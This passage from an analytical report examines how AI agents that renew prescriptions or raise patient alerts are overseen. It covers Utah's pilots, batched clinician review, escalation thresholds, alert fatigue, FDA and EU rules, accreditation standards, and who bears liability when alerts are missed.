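The office nevertheless decided not to require access to the record, because that would exclude many of the patients the pilot is meant to help. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book a free telehealth appointment, and note why any decline. It also argued that the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, although the list includes metformin and levothyroxine, and the same memorandum names kidney tests for metformin and thyroid tests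 as useful information in a health record.

For some riskier drugs, the office proposed rules that leave the agent less to decide. Before renewing apixaban, the agent would have to ask about signs of bleeding, symptoms of a stroke, new painkillers and planned procedures, and send the case to a physician if the patient answered "yes" to any question. It would escalate the case of the woman with black stools as soon as she reported them. Patients would also need a physician visit at about 90 days, reviews twice a year after that, and current laboratory results on file.

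The compulsory visit is probably the more important safeguard, because it doesn't require the agent to detect anything. A patient who misunderstands the question about stools, or whose kidneys are failing without symptoms, will still see a physician. The office proposed similar visits for patients on long-term prednisone and on chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug. It has removed flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, and butalbital, a headache medicine, from the list.

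Legion's pilot also relies on fixed triggers. Its agent must escalate signs of suicidal thinking, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that urgent cases are supposed to reach a clinician's queue within 24 business hours. If that means eight-hour working days, a suicidal patient's case could take three working days just to reach the queue, a delay that would make even a good trigger of little use.

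In a JAMA Health Forum commentary that TechTarget summarises, Michelle Mello of Stanford warns of "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes a tool after its adoption without facing the original level of scrutiny. Pavelle hopes to add injectable drugs once Doctronic's system has proved safe, and Utah has already authorised another company, Nolla Health, to go beyond renewals. Since October, Nolla's agent has assessed acne from face scans and prescribed creams and gels. Physicians check prescriptions in advance for the first 100 patients and weekly afterwards for the next 400, then check at least 10% each month, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). Reviewing prescriptions afterwards is easier to defend here than for blood thinners, because a week of the wrong acne cream will usually cause no more than dry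 or irritated skin. Nolla also met the medical board before approval, and the board chose the physician who oversees the reviews.

### The AI Resident and work in batches

Few prescribers support letting agents prescribe without a clinician's sign-off, but asking clinicians to review every case separately would interrupt them more often. *From digital servitude to AI residents* (Zhai and colleagues, 2026), an opinion article in PLOS Digital Health, proposes a compromise. Its "AI Resident" prepares low-risk work that follows a set protocol and presents it to a clinician in packages, with links to its sources. At high-risk steps, the design deliberately slows the clinician down. For example, a physician could receive a list of 20 routine prescription renewals at the end of the day, each linked to the relevant test results. A blood thinner would appear on a separate screen that asks the physician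 to confirm the latest kidney test.

Batching reduces the time a physician spends returning to interrupted work, but not the time spent reading requests. Suppose a physician gets 20 renewal requests a day, takes one minute to read each, and needs two minutes to get back into the interrupted work. Handling them as they arrive takes an hour. Handling them together at the end of the day takes 22 minutes, a saving of 38 minutes, because the physician still reads for 20 minutes but has to return to other work only once.

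If the physician finishes the batch in seven minutes, the other 15 minutes were saved by reading less. Some of that may be harmless, since following a link to a test result is quicker than searching the record. But approval is most likely to become routine when a batch contains near-identical, mostly correct renewals. If one renewal in 100 is wrong, a physician who reads 20 a day will see an error about once a week. A hospital could compare batches with individual requests by planting the same errors in both and measuring total time spent and the share of errors caught.

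Batching also delays every case in the package. A renewal that arrives at nine in the morning can usually wait until four in the afternoon, but a patient with black stools needs attention sooner. The AI Resident therefore still needs a threshold for separating low-risk cases from those that justify an interruption. If it batches an urgent case by mistake, a physician will still see it that afternoon. In the last phase of Utah's pilot, an urgent case the agent missed would have at most a one in ten chance of being in the monthly sample.

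## Who sets the rules and who answers for failures

An escalation can fail at any step between the patient's first signs and a clinician's response, and different people control different steps. In the invented example below, 100 patients need a clinician. The second column shows the share of the remaining patients who get through each step.

| Step | Share who get through | Patients left | Patients lost | Who has most control |
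|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system detects the problem | 90% | 90 | 10 | Developer, and whoever sets the threshold |
| The message arrives | 98% | 88 | 2 | Hospital IT staff |
| Someone notices it in time | 85% | 75 | 13 | Managers who decide staffing and alert volume |
| That person believes it | 80% | 60 | 15 | Developer and clinician |
| That person acts on it | 90% | 54 | 6 | Clinician, and managers who decide who has authority |

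The system detects 90 patients, but only 54 get help. Raising detection to 95% would increase the number helped to 57, while raising the share of messages noticed in time to 95% would increase it to 60. Each percentage point gained at either step helps about the same number of patients, but noticing has more room for improvement.

These figures assume that improving one step leaves the others unchanged. But lowering the threshold to detect more patients also produces more messages, and staff may then notice and believe a smaller share of them. If detection rose to 95% but noticing fell to 80% and belief to 75%, only 50 patients would get help, four fewer than before.

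### What an escalation procedure must specify

Hospitals can prevent some of these losses by deciding in advance who does what. A procedure for an agent that monitors patients at home might read as follows (all details are invented).

The deputy medical director sets the threshold and reviews it every month. Emergencies go to the duty nurse's phone. If the nurse does not accept one within 10 minutes, it goes to a second nurse, and after another 10 minutes the on-call physician's phone rings until someone answers. Once someone has spoken to the patient, the agent sends no more messages about that patient for four hours unless a new reading is worse. If the agent has processed no readings for 15 minutes, separate software alerts the duty nurse, who then reviews the raw readings. Changes to the model, its instructions or the threshold take effect only after the new version has rated a fixed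 set of past cases and the deputy medical director has approved the results.

Someone who sees both the missed cases and the staff's workload needs to be responsible for the threshold. That person also has to consider all of the hospital's tools together. *When AI Becomes Extra Work* (Modi, 2026) describes how uncoordinated tools from different vendors can produce overlapping alerts in the same electronic record. If six tools each send a nurse five alerts a shift, she gets 30, and each vendor may know only about its own five.

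A named backup can help more than a better model. If the backup notices half of the messages that the first nurse misses, the share noticed in time rises from 85% to 92.5%, and 59 of the 100 patients get help instead of 54. The gain will be smaller if both nurses are busy at the same times. The time limits also have to give the backup enough time to act. If a patient needs a call within an hour and the first nurse has 50 minutes to accept the message, the backup has only ten minutes to read the record and call the patient.

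Suppression rules, such as the four-hour pause in the example, can block messages that staff needed. The owner of the threshold should therefore get a count of blocked messages.

Staff may not notice when a system stops working, because they also get no alerts when nothing is wrong. Kaiser's software sends about ten alerts a day in a hospital with 350 ward patients, so a six-hour failure would stop only two or three. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, the guide for academic medical centres, recommends deciding in advance when an agent should pause automatically, who may pause and restart it, how staff will work while it is paused, and how often to test these arrangements. It also suggests a rehearsal, which might show that pausing the agent doesn't stop every part of the software, or that the fallback depends on someone who isn't there at night.

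Changes to the model or its instructions need approval because they can shift the escalation threshold even when nobody changes a numerical setting. Under Sentinel's instructions, for example, a "possible" immediate risk counts as an emergency, and changing that word to "likely" would reduce the number of emergencies. A new language model that applies the original wording more strictly might have the same effect. Dinc and Ardic warn that continuous adaptation without oversight makes an agent's behaviour harder to reproduce and complicates accountability. They recommend that changes follow update policies the hospital has set in advance.

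### Monitoring before and after launch

Before launch, a hospital can run the system silently on current patients, as Penda did in shadow mode. A silent trial shows how many messages staff would receive at each hour of the day and how many would be warranted. If the system produces ten alerts a day, a two-week trial yields 140. If 35 of them are warranted, the PPV is 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 18% to 33%, which is precise enough for planning staff time. However, the trial tests only the first step in the table above, because nobody has to notice or believe the alerts. The hospital also needs to decide whether someone will read the most urgent warnings during the trial.

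After launch, reviewers should check cases that the agent did not escalate as well as those it did. Suppose an agent leaves 10,000 cases a month unescalated and 100 of these patients needed a clinician. A random sample of 200 would contain two of them on average, and none in about 13% of months. Reviewers would find more missed patients by looking at cases just below the threshold, and at patients who later died or went to intensive care. But cases just below the threshold don't include errors the agent was confident about, and reviewing bad outcomes finds patients only after they have been harmed. Reviewers still need the random sample to estimate how often the agent misses someone.

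Average response times can hide dangerous delays. If staff answer 90 emergencies in three minutes each and another ten in 90 minutes each, the average is under 12 minutes. Tracking the share answered within the time limit for each hour and day would show these delays and might show that they occur at night.

An agent's sensitivity can also differ between groups of patients in ways the overall figure doesn't show. If 80 English speakers and 20 speakers of other languages need a clinician, an agent that detects 76 of the first group and 14 of the second has an overall sensitivity of 90%, but its sensitivity is 95% for English speakers and 70% for the others. Because small groups provide few cases, a hospital may have to combine several months of data to tell a real difference from chance.

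An agent's performance can also drift as patients, record-keeping or the software change. Counting escalations each week is a simple way to catch such changes early. If the count falls by a third while the number of patients stays the same, the agent may be making fewer needless escalations, or it may be missing sick patients. Reviewers have to read cases to find out which.

Override rates are easy to collect, but a safe ward and a dangerous one can have the same rate. Suppose that two wards each receive 100 alerts, of which 20 are warranted, and each overrides 80. Staff on the first ward follow all 20 warranted alerts. Staff on the second follow four warranted alerts and 16 needless ones, so they override the other 16 warranted alerts.

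Tracking overrides can also change how often clinicians override. Modi argues that when clinicians have to explain why they ignored the AI's advice, but not why they followed it, following it can seem safer than using their own judgment. The second ward's override rate might fall because nurses accept needless alerts to avoid the paperwork. Modi also cites a study by McDonald and colleagues in which clinicians who received more alerts reported a higher workload and more emotional exhaustion, even when the alerts had become more accurate. This is an association, but it suggests hospitals should monitor alert volume separately from accuracy.

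### American device rules

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. On 29 January 2026, it issued guidance on which decision-support software counts as a device. Software for clinicians falls outside the device rules only if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images, signals or patterns, such as readings from a continuous glucose monitor. It must also work with ordinary medical information, support a clinician's decision without directing it, and let the clinician independently review the basis for its recommendations.

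Urgent alarms fail the fourth criterion. The FDA reasons that a clinician with little time is unlikely to be able to review the basis of an alarm, and that automation bias increases when people must act quickly. According to National Law Review, time-critical software also used to fail the third criterion automatically, but the FDA's January revisions removed most of the language behind that rule. The change made little difference to alarms, because software must meet all four criteria to avoid device regulation.

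The FDA's examples of devices include software that alerts staff to possible sepsis or stroke, and software that detects deterioration from hourly pulse and oxygen readings. Another example predicts hospital admission for heart failure from measurements such as daily heart rate and blood pressure. An agent like Sentinel, which rates home readings by urgency, looks fairly similar to the heart failure tool. The time horizon can matter more than the method. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for a tool that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk from ordinary record data, but it does intend to enforce them for a tool that uses the same data to predict an event in the next 24 hours.

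Drug interaction warnings, allergy warnings and preventive care reminders can fall outside the FDA's medical device rules. The FDA therefore does not review many of the alerts that compete with a sepsis alarm for a clinician's attention.

The guidance sets no maximum number of alerts. It recommends presenting the basis of a recommendation in a way that "avoids information overload", but this concerns how much information each message contains. The guidance is not legally binding, although the law it interprets is.

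LaRocco and colleagues report that the FDA has not cleared any autonomous prescribing service. A bill in Congress, H.R. 238, would allow an AI system to qualify as a prescriber. Utah has set its own terms through contracts with companies, and Legion's agent must match physicians' decisions at minimum rates. Regulators can therefore set numerical requirements for an agent's accuracy, but none of these rules sets one for alert volume.

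### The EU's human-oversight duty

The EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it. Hospitals that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

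None of these duties applies yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, including emergency patient triage, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. A European Union amendment that took effect in July 2026 set these dates. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that the technical standards and arrangements for checking compliance were not ready. The European Commission can also limit some requirements, including those on human oversight, where a product's own safety law gives equivalent protection.

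Many systems will remain exempt after those dates. The duties apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly, and a company can keep selling new copies of the old design. Replacing an agent's language model would probably count as a significant change, but it is less clear whether rewording its instructions would, even if that doubled the number of escalations. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

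The Act does not specify how many alerts one person can oversee. A regulator could argue that a nurse with 200 alerts a shift can't oversee the system effectively, but would have to decide at what point oversight stops being effective.

### Accreditation standards for hospitals

The Joint Commission's standards come closest to requiring the procedure described above. Its alarm standard is part of its *National Performance Goals* (2025), which took effect in January 2026. According to OR Manager's *Joint Commission releases National Performance Goal briefs* (2025), these goals replaced an earlier set of safety goals without adding new requirements.

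Accredited hospitals must identify their most important alarms, considering the risk to patients if nobody responds and whether an alarm adds needlessly to noise and fatigue. They must then write policies on appropriate settings, how staff respond, and who may set, change or turn off alarm limits. For critical test results, they must specify who reports to whom and how quickly. They also need written criteria that describe the early signs of deterioration and the action to take.

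These standards leave two gaps for AI agents. The alarm standard covers "clinical alarm systems" but does not specify whether an agent's text message to a nurse counts as an alarm. It also leaves the settings to each hospital, so a hospital could comply fully with the standard even if its written policy results in far too many alerts for its nurses.

The Joint Commission has also issued guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which works with health organisations, technology companies and patient groups. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* recommends that hospitals name someone to lead the use of AI and ask vendors whether they will validate a tool on patients like the hospital's own. Under the guidance, hospitals should also check tools more often if those tools inform clinical decisions, and make sure that vendors tell them about model changes. The guidance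 encourages confidential reports of safety events to an independent organisation, such as unsafe recommendations, a major drop in performance after an update, and biased outputs. These examples don't include a correct alert that a nurse missed among dozens of others, although a hospital could report one.

In 2026, the Joint Commission launched a certification programme based on this work. It is voluntary, and Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* notes that the certification does not validate individual tools, so a certified hospital can still use a tool with a badly chosen threshold.

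A universal limit on alerts would be hard to justify, because a rapid response team can answer more than a ward nurse. Regulators or accreditors could instead require each hospital to set a limit for each role and use response times to show that staff can keep up.

### One ignored alert among sixty

Suppose a nurse receives 60 alerts in a 12-hour shift. Each takes five minutes to check, and three are warranted. She dismisses one of those three, and the patient dies. The family could blame the nurse who dismissed the alert, the hospital that let 60 alerts reach her, or the developer that chose the default threshold.

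Negligence generally depends on whether someone took reasonable care. One well-known American test, which Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, compares the burden of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by its severity. Ignoring the alert looks careless by this test, because the alert had a one in 20 chance of being warranted and checking it would have taken five minutes.

But the same is true of the other 59 alerts, and checking all of them would have taken five hours of the nurse's shift, during which her other patients would have gone without care. She looks negligent if the court considers only the alert she dismissed, but the hospital looks worse if the court considers the whole shift, because it chose a workload no nurse could manage safely. The result may therefore depend on whether the records include the other 59 alerts and what she was doing when each arrived.

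In a lawsuit, a hospital's alarm policy and regular audits are evidence of care, but an audit that found too many alerts and led to no changes is evidence that the hospital knew of the danger. Some hospitals might therefore prefer not to audit their alerts. Confidential reporting, which the Joint Commission and CHAI recommend, reduces that incentive but also means that patients learn less about what went wrong.

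The developer can reply that the hospital was free to change the threshold. That defence is weaker if the developer did not disclose how many false alerts to expect, or if the hospital could not change the setting. Claims against developers have also been difficult in the United States because courts have disagreed about whether software is a product under product liability law. A revised EU directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, expressly counts software as a product.

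LaRocco and colleagues, drawing on work by Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, describe a "many-hands problem" in which so many people contribute to an AI system's action that clinicians may end up answering for decisions they could not meaningfully check. The researchers propose dividing responsibility by the kind of uncertainty. If several treatments were reasonable and the clinician chose one, responsibility rests more naturally with the clinician. If the system had seen too few similar patients and acted anyway, it rests more plausibly with the developer, who failed to limit the system to cases it could handle.

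This division gives developers a reason to make their systems defer on unfamiliar patients. It also requires a record of what the system estimated about each patient at the time, because average accuracy figures from before launch can't show which kind of uncertainty was present. However, it does not resolve the case of the 60 alerts. The software was right about the patient who died, so neither kind of uncertainty caused the death, and the proposal does not cover what the hospital owes for the number of alerts.

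In the same researchers' survey, prescribers held organisations more responsible than individuals for harm from an agent's prescription. They were not rating harm from an alert that a clinician had ignored, and a court might decide differently.

### Whether fear of liability causes too many escalations

Critics of noisy alerts sometimes argue that developers escalate too much because a missed case can lead to a lawsuit, while a needless alert has almost no consequences for them. The threshold formula shows how this could happen. If a missed case causes 19 times as much loss as a needless escalation, the threshold that minimizes total loss is 5%. Suppose the developer bears half the loss from each missed case but only a tenth of the loss from each needless escalation, and clinicians bear the rest. The developer's best threshold is then 0.1/(0.1 + 9.5), or about 1%.

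A company can also have an incentive to escalate too few cases. If its agent acts by default, it may have to pay a physician for every escalation, and so bear the full cost of the needless ones. If it bears only a tenth of the cost of missed cases, perhaps because most never come to light, the threshold that minimizes its own costs is 1/(1 + 1.9), or 34%. Its agent would then fail to escalate many patients whom a clinician should see. Doctronic, for example, has talked of tuning its agent to approve more requests.

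The claim is therefore more plausible for alerting tools than for agents that act by default. But even developers of alerting tools who fear liability face commercial pressure to limit alerts, because hospitals can drop a product that bothers their staff, as UC Davis Health did with BioButton. Developers may also choose low thresholds for other reasons, such as to advertise high sensitivity. Comparing default thresholds before and after a change in the law would help separate these explanations.

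Regulation and contracts can change the same incentives. Because urgent alarms count as medical devices in the United States, a developer may prefer to show a ranked list that clinicians can read when they have time. The list would interrupt them less but could delay emergency care. A hospital could also set a limit on needless alerts in its contract and charge the vendor for any above it, so that these alerts cost the vendor money as well as taking nurses' time. The contract would need a similar penalty for missed cases, or the vendor could meet the limit by raising the alert threshold.
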